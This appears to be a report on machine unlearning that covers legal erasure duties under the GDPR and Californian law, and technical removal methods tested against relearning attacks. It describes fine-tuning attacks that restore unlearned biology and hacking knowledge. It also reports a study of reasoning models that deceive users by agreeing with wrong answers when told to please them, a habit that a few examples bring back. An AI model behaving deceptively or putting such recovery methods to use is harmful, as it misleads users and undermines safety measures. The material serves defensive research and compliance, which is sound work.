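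The Opinion mentions unlearning in its discussion of "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets a company use personal data without consent if the individual's interests do not override its own. The EDPB suggests that a company could strengthen its case by letting people report that a model has memorised their data and then assessing unlearning techniques to deal with it. The company could also use techniques after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". Companies could easily misread this part of the Opinion, because the EDPB offers these measures as additional safeguards and does not say that either would satisfy a valid request under Article 17.

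### Retraining, filters and proof of erasure

The most specific official advice on requests to remove personal data from a model comes from France's data protection authority, the CNIL. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) describes retraining as the most effective response, because it removes the data from the model itself. A company can collect several requests and retrain periodically, filtering the model's output in the meantime. If retraining would be disproportionate, the company can use filters instead, but must show that nobody can circumvent them. The CNIL prefers filters with general rules that block personal data over a blacklist of people who have complained. It describes unlearning as a promising field of research and does not include it among the two main techniques available today.

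Whether retraining is disproportionate depends on how sensitive the data are, what harm disclosure could do and what the remedy costs. In one of the CNIL's two examples, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that correctly describes people's public functions, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In the other, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the company must in principle offer a solution. Ms Varga's case is much closer to the second, because her records include health information and the company only has to repeat a late and fairly cheap stage of training.

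Some legal scholars would go further than the CNIL, which lets cost limit what a person can demand. Graßhoff and colleagues cite an argument that Article 17 entitles people to full retraining, since no other method comes with a proven guarantee. The disagreement is unsettled, and it matters most for large models trained from scratch. A company that refuses a request because of cost should keep it on file, because the CNIL warns that better unlearning techniques may oblige companies to grant requests they can refuse today.

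The EDPB also commissioned a technical report on how to implement these rights, Shrishak's *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*. Shrishak concludes that deleting the model and retraining it on the remaining data effectively implements the right to erasure, while approximate unlearning lacks strong guarantees. One reason is that two models can have similar weights even if they share no training data, so resemblance to a retrained model does not prove that particular data have been removed. Shrishak also considers membership inference an unreliable test of unlearning, because a well-built model may resist it even if nothing has been unlearned.

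The EDPB published the document in 2025 with a notice that the opinions are the author's, though it is often cited as the Board's own view. It dates from March 2024, before most of the relearning experiments, but its scepticism about approximate unlearning has held up well. Its remark that companies can avoid erasure duties only by using completely anonymised data is sound, but it doesn't much help a company that has already trained on client records.

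In the EDPB's review, published in February 2026, 32 authorities examined erasure at 764 organisations of all kinds. The review was not about AI models, but two of its findings also apply to them. The EDPB recommends that organisations verify erasure and be able to demonstrate it, and it commends systems that automatically record each deletion. A deletion log would show that a company removed the training records, but it would contain no information about the model's weights, which need a separate technical audit.

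Several authorities also found that some organisations that anonymise data in response to deletion requests had only replaced names with codes or masked part of a record, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. Suppressing knowledge in a model is closely comparable, although this is an inference, because in both cases the organisation hides the information from ordinary users but keeps it in a form that someone could restore. A company that relies on approximate unlearning should expect an authority to ask how its method differs from masking.

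Half of the responding authorities also had concerns about backups. Where it would be unwise to alter a backup, the EDPB expects organisations to record erasure requests so that they can reapply them if they restore the old data. The same precaution makes sense for models. If the company in case B has to return to an earlier checkpoint, it will need a list of the erasure requests it has met since it saved that checkpoint.

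### When a model passes through several companies

A developer may release a model that a second company fine-tunes and a third builds into a product. Graßhoff and colleagues call the later versions "models in the dark", because companies seldom know of anyone more than one step away in the chain. Ms Varga might complain to the maker of a product that inherited her data from a model she has never heard of. If only that company erases her data, the data will remain in all the other versions.

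The developer's duties depend on how it distributed the model:

| Distribution | Duty after erasing the data | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It runs the model as a service | Update its own copy | Only those of unlearning or retraining itself |
| It gave the model to particular companies | Notify each of them, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort (Article 19) | Sending out many gigabytes, and getting recipients to switch |
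| It published the model | Take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing the data (Article 17(2)) | Nobody knows who has a copy |

For the second situation, the CNIL says the developer must supply an updated model and, if necessary, require its users by contract to run only a regularly updated version. For the third, Graßhoff and colleagues note that people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. They suggest building an update mechanism into published models, as in ordinary software, but say the remaining obstacles include limited bandwidth and weak enforcement.

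An update also creates a risk, because anyone who keeps the old version can compare it with the new one, and the difference can reveal what the developer removed, as the attacks on paired models showed. For open weights, the developer may have to choose between leaving the data in circulation and releasing an update that could reveal them. It is unclear which choice the law requires. The problem is more manageable in case B because customers' fine-tuned models all stay on the company's servers. The company can rebuild them on the retrained assistant, although it has to run each customer's fine-tuning again.

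Graßhoff and colleagues conclude that companies do not yet have the technical means to meet many GDPR requirements. Approximate unlearning methods may leave traces of the data, there is no standard way to verify them, and removing a lot of data can seriously damage a model. It is also unclear whether a company could refuse a deletion request because of that damage. The paper surveys legal and technical literature and includes no experiments. Its conclusion is too broad for a company that can afford to retrain, but it applies to one that received a finished model from someone else and never had the training data.

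### Deletion under American law

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask larger businesses to delete personal information collected from them. A business has 45 days to respond and can extend this once by another 45 if it gives notice. It must also pass the request on to its service providers. Since January 2025 the statute has recognised that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which makes Hamburg's position hard to maintain in California. The statute does not prescribe a method for deleting information from such a system. The Delete Act requires data brokers to collect deletion requests from a state platform at least every 45 days, starting in August 2026. Companies should check these periods against the current Civil Code before writing them into a procedure.

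The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. Both orders came from settlements, so they bind only those companies. Because both required destruction, neither case tested whether unlearning would have been enough.

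### Hazardous capabilities

The rules on dangerous knowledge differ because no individual has a right to its removal. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk. In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) identify six ways unlearning might help developers comply with the Act: improving accuracy, reducing bias, resisting attacks on confidential data, removing the effects of poisoned training data, curbing other harmful outputs and complying with copyright law. They urge lawmakers to endorse unlearning explicitly as a means of compliance, which the Act does not do.

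For hazardous outputs, Marino and colleagues find unlearning methods inadequate, largely for the reasons Bogen and colleagues gave against trying to remove a whole subject. The proposed measure of success is whether the specific unwanted behaviour has stopped. That is reasonable for a hosted model but too weak for an open-weight one, because a model that meets this standard on the day of release can relearn the behaviour in an afternoon of fine-tuning.

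In their copyright example, they assume that a developer who trains on a work after the rights holder has opted out commits the violation during training. Unlearning may prevent the model from reproducing the work, but it does not make the earlier use lawful.

A voluntary Code of Practice spells out the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The first draft, which Marino and colleagues used, counted help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the systemic risks. The safety and security chapter of the final version, from July 2025, is more directly relevant to relearning. It says mitigations should be robust enough to withstand fine-tuning attacks, and its examples of mitigations include filtering training data but not unlearning. In the United States, draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the misuse of dual-use models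 is also voluntary.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is a binding law that has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks. It does not require unlearning or the removal of training data. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing threshold that brings a model under the law, but this does not oblige developers to test fine-tuned copies. A company would take a legal risk as well as a technical one if it published a claim to have removed virology knowledge from its model while knowing that a short relearning test had restored it.

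The company in case A probably falls outside both laws. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is about a fourteenth of the European threshold. European regulators can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, but unless they do, the company's promise about virology is largely voluntary. General law on misleading claims still applies to the promise.

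### No ruling on relearning

No authority appears to have decided whether a company has erased personal data if fine-tuning can bring them back, or whether a hazardous capability counts as mitigated in that case. The texts that come closest have very different legal force:

| Text | Force | Closest it comes to relearning |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Binding | Requires erasure without naming a technique |
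| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | Guidance addressed to authorities | Tests count only against the attacks tried |
| CNIL guidance | Advice from one national authority | Filters must be impossible to circumvent |
| Shrishak | One expert's view | Approximate unlearning lacks strong guarantees |
| AI Act | Binding | Requires mitigation of systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Mitigations should withstand fine-tuning attacks |
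| California's frontier AI law | Binding | Prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk |

Until a regulator or court rules on the question, the cautious course for personal data is to treat anything that a relearning test recovers with little effort as still in the model. This is inferred from the EDPB's emphasis on what people can extract by reasonable means. The EDPB counts the means available to the company and its staff as well as to outsiders. This weakens the otherwise reasonable argument that a hosted model with no fine-tuning service is different because outsiders can't train it, since the company and its staff still can.

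### What to tell the person who asked

The CNIL recommends telling people whether the company interpreted their request as covering the training data, the model or both, and what it did about each. This matters most when the company has deleted the data from the dataset but not from the model. If the company cannot determine whether the model memorised someone's data, the CNIL advises telling the person so.

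The replies below apply this advice to Ms Varga. Their wording is inferred from the guidance, and no regulator has prescribed it. If the company has retrained the assistant, it could write:

> We took your request to cover our records and the AI assistant we trained on them. We have deleted your 60 support conversations and replaced the assistant with one trained without them. We have also deleted the earlier versions. Our backups will contain the conversations until [date], but we will not use them for training. We are keeping your invoices until [date] because tax law requires it.

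The company should send this only if every sentence is true, including the one about earlier versions, which also covers customers' fine-tuned copies. If it has used approximate unlearning, it has to say less:

> We have deleted your support conversations from our records and training data. Our AI assistant had already learned from them. We have since changed it, and it did not reveal your details in our tests. We also filter its answers. Some information about you may still be in the model, and someone able to train it further might recover that information. By [date], we will replace the model with one trained without your conversations. If you are not satisfied, you can complain to [authority] or go to court.

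The second reply is honest, but that alone does not satisfy Article 17. An authority could still find that the company should have retrained immediately, especially since retraining costs little in this case. If the company does not plan to retrain, it must leave out the promise to do so and explain why it considers retraining disproportionate.

The company should not write in either case that the assistant "has forgotten" her or "can no longer produce" her details, because even a retrained model can guess a phone number or infer an illness from what a user types in. After approximate unlearning, the company's own tests cannot support the claim "we have erased your data from our AI."

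## Choosing how to remove the data or capability

The company in case B can honestly tell Ms Varga that her records are gone from its assistant only if the assistant's weights were never trained on them. Retraining from scratch without the records achieves this, as would having left them out from the start. Distillation, which trains a fresh model on an unlearned model's outputs, may come close. Ordinary unlearning edits weights that were trained on the data, and hardened unlearning is meant to make that edit harder to reverse. The options differ in cost, in how precisely they remove the target and in how well the removal survives fine-tuning.

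### Retraining without the data

To retrain a model, a developer deletes the forget set from the training data, returns to the last checkpoint saved before the model saw any of it, and repeats the training that followed. If the data were in the original training text, no such checkpoint exists and the developer has to start from random weights.

The price of retraining therefore depends mostly on when the data entered training. If the model in case A learned from 15 trillion tokens, repeating its training takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, using the earlier estimate of six per parameter per token. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 500,000 hours, which would cost $1 million at $2 an hour. If the assistant in case B has 70 billion parameters and the support conversations total 50 million tokens, one training pass over them takes about 15 GPU-hours and costs about $30.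 These illustrative estimates leave out staff, failed runs and testing, but no plausible correction would close a gap of more than 30,000 to one.

Retraining is also the most precise option, because the company can leave out Ms Varga's 60 conversations and keep everyone else's. It has to find every copy, including any training examples that its staff or the old assistant based on her conversations. The retrained assistant then retains nothing from them, so later fine-tuning can teach it only what the new data contain or imply. Judging from the cost estimate, it would be sensible to train on personal records last and save a checkpoint just before.

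### Filtering the data before training

Filtering also leaves the data out, but before the first training run. Nobody has a list of the texts to leave out for a subject such as virology, so the developer must first find them among hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered out texts related to biological threats.

They had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, were kept without further checks. A small classifier then scored the rest, and those it rated as likely to concern biological threats were removed. An article about Albert Camus would be kept at the first step. A notice telling people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens might go to the classifier, which should keep it. The classifier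 added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and all the filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keyword search flagged, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set and 9.4% in the shorter final stage. By the estimate above, each training run would cost only about $30,000, because the models trained on far less text than a commercial model does.

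The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP biology documents, changing all the weights in some runs and using LoRA in others. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as earlier defences added after training had withstood.

The comparison included circuit breaking, one of the strongest of those earlier defences. As O'Brien and colleagues explain, it trains LoRA adapters to make the model's activations on forbidden text orthogonal to the original ones, so it shares the suspected weakness of other LoRA-based unlearning. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on biological threats.

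At the rates assumed above, this ten-thousand-step attack takes about nine GPU-hours and costs less than $20, well within the $50,000 that Case A's claim allows the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands more. They argue that good training data may be the real obstacle, since assembling a dangerous collection would take money and expertise. This is plausible, but they did not measure how the effort spent collecting data affects an attack's success. The argument is also weaker for knowledge that is in published papers.

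Filtering does not stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract of the right paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but every combination of defenses failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. This failure would not refute Case A's claim, which excludes answers that a user provides, but it would matter a great deal to a company whose model can search the web.

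Precision is harder to judge. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities, but the company in case A has promised to keep its model's scores in general biology and medicine within two points. Those subjects share the most vocabulary with the forbidden one, so a keyword filter is most likely to lower scores there, and the company would need to test them separately.

Filtering also works better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which had been trained on text filtered for toxic content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that filtering works on precise scientific knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without knowing any rare facts. Their own evidence comes from multiple-choice tests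 of models of a single size that had not been trained as chatbots.

### A filtered genome model that recovered quickly

The model Evo 2 predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well this exclusion worked in the 7-billion-parameter version, using a set of evaluations called BioRiskEval.

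In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on a genus of papillomaviruses but held back one species. They then measured the model's perplexity on that species, a score that falls as the model gets better at predicting the next letter of a sequence. Within 50 steps, or 0.72 hours on one GPU, perplexity had fallen to its level on harmless DNA from the model's training data. The same thing happened with a genus of herpesviruses.

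Holding back a whole genus and training on the rest of its family made recovery much harder. After 1,000 steps, perplexity on the held-back papillomaviruses had dropped by about 20% but was still above the level for harmless DNA. For the herpesviruses, even 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement.

Another test measured how well Evo 2 could rank mutations by their effect on a virus. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps raised the correlation with laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. But Wei and colleagues reached 0.159 without fine-tuning, by using a small set of measured mutations to fit a simple linear formula, called a probe, to Evo 2's internal activations. Evo 2 had apparently learned information relevant to viruses from the genomes its developers kept.

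These correlations are low. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* says that a correlation of around 0.2 is far too weak for reliable misuse. The unfiltered protein model did no better, so Evo 2 had little to recover on this measure.

Neither group tested why filtering resisted relearning in one case but not the other, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is that the attacker's training data overlapped more with the removed data when that data was genomes than when it was scientific papers. Species in the same genus have similar genomes, so the relatives supplied much of the missing sequence, and recovery became harder when Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus. Facts in scientific papers overlap less, so learning how one microbe spreads does not reveal the properties of another.

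The data left after filtering probably matters too. Evo 2 still learned from many other organisms, whose proteins follow the same chemistry as viral ones, and this may be why the probe worked. The measurements also differ, since perplexity falls as soon as a model learns general patterns, whereas answering a WMDP question often requires one specific fact.

A filtered model is in effect its own reference model, because it has no removed knowledge to relearn. Its recovery fraction would be about zero even if an attacker taught it the whole subject in an hour. The species experiment therefore measured how quickly Evo 2 could learn something new from close relatives. An attacker has no reason to care whether a model is learning or relearning, so a safety claim about a filtered model should state the score an attacker can reach with a given budget, as well as the comparison with a reference model.

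### Filtering in a released model

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026, is an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training data and compared the result with a version trained without those cuts. The comparison used Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

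| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% |

The unfiltered version scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, and filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The released model is therefore still far better at hacking than the model it replaced.

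Moonshot filtered its data much later in training than O'Brien and colleagues did. The launch post on Kimi, Moonshot's product site, describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had learned. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot cut the material from a late stage of text training and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding. Most of the remaining skill probably comes from that coding ability, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing it. A filter cannot remove what the model can rebuild from material the developer wants to keep, as with school chemistry and toxic molecules.

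The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep its open weights from pushing the frontier of hacking capability. Filtering kept K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's open model on this test, while the unfiltered version would have scored above it. But an attacker who wants a higher-scoring model can download DeepSeek's.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes Moonshot's announcement as a launch post rather than a technical report. The results in the news coverage compare the filtered and unfiltered versions as trained and include no test of whether fine-tuning restores the missing 9.5 points. Anyone who wants to rely on the lower score should ask Moonshot for such a test or run one on the published weights.

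### Ordinary unlearning

Ordinary unlearning takes the least compute, because it is a short round of fine-tuning with a method such as gradient ascent, NPO or RMU, but its effects are easy to reverse. Łucki and colleagues recovered most of an RMU model's knowledge of biology by fine-tuning it on ten harmless examples. Ordinary unlearning is therefore useful only for making unwanted answers less likely in a hosted model that customers cannot train.

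The amount of general knowledge a model loses under RMU varies a great deal with the settings. The RMU model that Łucki and colleagues attacked had lost about one point on a test of general knowledge. When Xiao, Xu and colleagues applied RMU to the biology material in a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 65.1% to 45.5% (*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, 2026). A developer therefore can't assume that its own model will have the same side effects as a published one.

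### Hardened unlearning with minor components

Xiao and colleagues propose an explanation for why relearning is so easy, and a method based on it. They recorded a model's activations on the forget set and calculated the directions along which these vary most, known as principal components. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning with gradient ascent mainly changed the activations along the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along the minor components.

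They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses along component *k*:

$$R_k\approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where σ²_k is the variance of the activations along that component, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose an attack reverses 95% of the change along a dominant component. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack reverses only 3%. An attack ten times as long reverses 26%, and one a hundred times as long reverses 95%.

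This formula implies that changing minor components makes an attack take longer but not impossible. Xiao and colleagues also argue that even unlimited training could not reliably restore the minor components, because the updates along them average out across examples. Both arguments rest on a simplified, linear model of training, so they are better evidence for how the method could resist relearning than for a guarantee that it will.

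The method, minor component unlearning, subtracts the dominant part of each activation **h** before calculating the unlearning loss:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{minor}}=\mathbf{h}-VV^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

The columns of the matrix *V* are the *K* unit-length directions to subtract, namely the direction of the average activation and the largest principal components. The product *VV*ᵀ**h** is the part of the activation that lies along them. Changes along these directions have little effect on the loss, so training has to reduce the loss through changes along the minor directions.

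To test the minor-components method, Xiao and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned it on 80% of them and measured its accuracy on the other 20%. They also combined the method with MLP Breaking and with collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR). MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers to right angles with their original values. CIR removes dominant components from each weight update, whereas the minor-components method removes them from the loss. The base model scored 64.0% on the biology questions and 57.6% on the computer security questions.

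| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned | Security, unlearned | Security, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With minor components | 29.1% | 57.5% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With both | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

With the minor-components method and CIR combined, the model's biology score after relearning was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and its general knowledge score had fallen by less than a point. CIR accounts for most of the improvement on both subjects, so a developer who adopted only the minor-components method, the one in the paper's title, would get almost none of the protection.

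The method is also sensitive to its settings. With *K* at 2 instead of 8, the biology score after relearning was 36.7%, worse than with CIR and no minor-components step. This sensitivity suggests that a developer should choose *K* on one group of facts and report the result on another. Xiao and colleagues also found smaller relearning gaps on two other models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, but they did not test whether compressing the model or prompting it cleverly brings the knowledge back.

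### Hardened unlearning of a behaviour

Some removals target a model's behavior. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Both would often answer a factual question correctly when asked neutrally, but then agree with a user's wrong answer when instructed to please the user. A developer cannot filter out this behavior the way they would filter out a fact, because the model needs to keep the knowledge and lose only the habit of contradicting it to please the user.

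Tang and Khanna collected cases where a model switched to a false answer under pressure, and trained it to give its own neutral answer under the same pressure. This method, counterfactual distillation, nearly eliminated the deception but also taught the models to ignore their instructions. QwQ went from keeping 27 of the 30 secrets it was instructed to keep to keeping 2. An improved method, PACT, trains the model to acknowledge the pressure in its reasoning before answering honestly, and also trains it on harmless instructions. With PACT, QwQ kept 28 secrets, and its deception rate fell from 66.6% to 1.0%.

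Relearning undid both methods. Ten fine-tuning steps, each on one example of a deceptive answer, raised the PACT models' rate of false answers on other questions from 2.9% to 59.3% for QwQ and from 6.8% to 78.6% for the DeepSeek model. The increase was partly ordinary learning, because the attack taught deception directly. But the same ten examples made the base models give false answers to only 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously answered truthfully, so the PACT models had probably kept some of the old behaviour.

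To make counterfactual distillation more resistant to relearning, Tang and Khanna simulated the attack during training. At each training step, they ran 16 simulated relearning steps, calculated the weight change that would make the attacked model honest again, and applied that change to the model from before the attack. This took ten times as much computation per training step. After relearning on ten real examples, only 4.0% of QwQ's answers and 10.7% of the DeepSeek model's were false.

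The defence failed on QwQ with twenty-five examples. It also failed on both models when the attacker trained at three times the simulated learning rate, which brought the rates back to 72.9% and 49.5%. The defence worked only up to roughly the strength of the simulated attack. A developer who uses this kind of hardening should test it with more steps and higher learning rates than the simulation used.

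Hardening also left the side effects of counterfactual distillation in place. The hardened QwQ kept only 2 of the 30 secrets, and its compliance with harmless instructions was 70.6%, compared with 94.2% for the base model. Tang and Khanna suggest combining the rehearsal with PACT as the next step. Until someone shows that this works, a developer has to choose between a removal that lasts a little longer and a model that follows its instructions.

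Harmless fine-tuning weakened the removal much less. After 100 steps on honest answers to related questions, the models with plain counterfactual distillation gave false answers in only 2.2% and 5.8% of cases. For a hosting company, such a removal may therefore survive fine-tuning on most customers' data, but not fine-tuning by a customer who sets out to reverse it. To guard against such customers, the company could re-apply the unlearning after each customer's fine-tuning.

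### Distillation into a fresh model

Distillation usually means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. To use it for removal, a developer first unlearns the forget set in the old model, then trains a student from random weights to match that model's probabilities for each next token:

$$L_{\text{distil}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{unlearned}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

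KL divergence measures how far the student's output probabilities are from the teacher's. The student never receives the teacher's weights. If unlearning has suppressed a fact so thoroughly that no trace of it reaches the teacher's outputs, the student can't learn it from them. Suppression may therefore be good enough in a teacher, even though it is a serious weakness in the unlearned model itself.

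The evidence is thin. O'Brien and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who reached similar conclusions by distilling students of at most 500 million parameters, a sixteenth of the size of the model in case A. Tang and Khanna's result offers some indirect support. Their counterfactual distillation also trained on a model's own outputs, but it kept the old weights, and ten examples undid it. This suggests that the fresh weights are what make removal durable, although the two experiments had different targets and very different models.

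Distilling a model into a student of the same size costs roughly a third more than retraining on the same amount of text, because training takes six operations per parameter per token and running the teacher adds about two more. For the model in case A, the total is about $1.3 million. Distillation saves money only if the student is smaller or can learn from less text. A developer who still has the original training data would usually do better to filter it and retrain.

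The method makes more sense for a company that received a finished model from someone else, or that cannot tell which documents the model learned the forbidden subject from. Because such a company uses unlearning instead of a filter, how precisely it removes the subject depends on the teacher. The student will copy any damage that unlearning did to other subjects, along with any forbidden knowledge that remains in the teacher's outputs. The company should test those outputs thoroughly before training the student, and should give the student the same relearning test as any other candidate.

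For personal data, distillation also gives weaker assurance than retraining that the records are gone. The student learns from the output probabilities of a model that learned from the records, and those probabilities could carry small traces of them. After retraining, a company can point to the data it used, but after distillation it would have to show that no traces survived.

### Choosing for cases A and B

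In Case B, the company should retrain, because retraining is exact and takes little compute. Until the new assistant is ready, the company should use output filters, and it could also apply ordinary unlearning as long as it does not describe the result as erasure.

In Case A, the company should filter the virology out of its training data and train again if it can spend about $1 million. Otherwise, the most promising candidate is MLP Breaking with both CIR and minor components, because the tests of that combination used a model of the same size and similar questions.

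Neither choice guarantees that the company's claim is true. Its attack budget of $50,000 buys 25,000 GPU-hours, enough to train one of O'Brien and colleagues' models from scratch, and none of these experiments tested a removal against an attack with nearly that much compute. With that much compute and the right texts, an attacker can teach virology to almost any model. The company can hope to show that its model gives the attacker little advantage over a reference model. If an unlearned model fails that test, the company should keep the weights private.

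The table applies these judgments, which are inferred from the experiments and the cost estimates, to both cases.

| Option | Cost, precision and durability | Suits | Case A: public weights, virology | Case B: one client's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the data | Cheap if the data came late, very expensive otherwise; exact; nothing left to relearn | Known records from a late stage of training | Needs a filter first, because nobody has a list of the documents | **Best choice**, at about $30 per pass |
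| Filtering before training | Filter is cheap, but an existing model needs full retraining; may remove harmless neighbours; the strongest results for facts in text | A new model, or a new version of an old one | **Best choice** if the company can spend about $1 million | Keep such records out of future training |
| Ordinary unlearning | Very cheap; side effects vary; a few examples can undo it | Hosted models that outsiders cannot train | Unsuitable | Stopgap until retraining |
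| Hardened unlearning | Moderate; needs careful tuning; can fail beyond the attack it was built for | Models that are too expensive to retrain | Fallback, if it passes a relearning test at the full budget | Unnecessary |
| Distillation into a fresh model | About as much as retraining; copies the teacher's faults; promising in small models | Finished models without their training data | Worth a trial in a small model first | Unnecessary, and harder to defend as erasure |

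## Choosing the training data and comparison models for a relearning test

The company in case A claims that an attacker with $50,000 can reach a recovery fraction of at most 10% on virology. To check this, its staff have to fine-tune the unlearned model as an attacker would and measure how much virology knowledge it regains. The result depends on the training data and on which other models get the same training, so the staff should choose both before they start. The steps below combine the procedures of several research groups, and no official standard prescribes them.

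1. Write the forget set as questions with short, specific answers, and put questions that share information into one group.
2. Split the groups at random into accessible facts, which the testers may use for fine-tuning, and held-out facts, which they use only for measuring.
3. Assemble five kinds of fine-tuning data: the accessible facts, related public text, text with a similar sentence form, ordinary customer data and unrelated text.
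4. Search every dataset for the held-out answers, and delete any passage that states or implies one.
5. Obtain the base model and a reference model, or the best available substitute for a reference model.
6. Give the base, reference and unlearned models identical fine-tuning on each dataset.
7. Put the held-out questions to all three models before and after fine-tuning, in each format that users are likely to use.
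8. Check the reference model first. If it has improved on the held-out questions, the fine-tuning taught it something, and the testers have to remove the leak or subtract its effect.

### Holding back part of the forget set

The idea of splitting the forget set comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They define removal strictly. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and a developer unlearns this. The information is gone only if the weights would have come out the same, apart from random variation in training, had the true year been 1949. In symbols:

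$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

Here *Y* is the correct answer, θ are the weights before unlearning, *U* is the unlearning procedure, and *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

The developer unlearns the whole forget set. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on the accessible facts in that set and tests it on the held-out ones. Knowing when the WHO was founded doesn't help anyone guess the year of a particular earthquake, so a model that gets the held-out years right must still have stored them. The attack works when unlearning has made the model generally suppress such answers, because training that undoes the suppression for some facts tends to undo it for the others.

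Deeb and Roger ran a relearning test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with four sets of multiple-choice questions. These covered the years of major 20th-century events, subjects from MMLU, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and the birth years of invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. They compared unlearning by RMU, by gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and by training on wrong answers. The unlearning used plain sentences. For the attack, they fine-tuned on 628 multiple-choice questions from each set and held out 157.

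On the three sets of facts from the model's original training, the attack raised accuracy on the held-out facts to at least 88% of the base model's for every unlearning method tested. These unlearned models had kept at least 95% of their accuracy on the retain set, but stronger unlearning did not help much. When RMU was applied to the event years so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, accuracy on the held-out years was still high after the attack.

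The 88% is a ratio of raw accuracies, which somewhat overstates recovery because a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% of four-option questions right. If the base model scores 60%, 88% of that is 52.8%, and with a reference model at 30%, the recovery fraction would be 76%. Most of the knowledge was still there by either measure.

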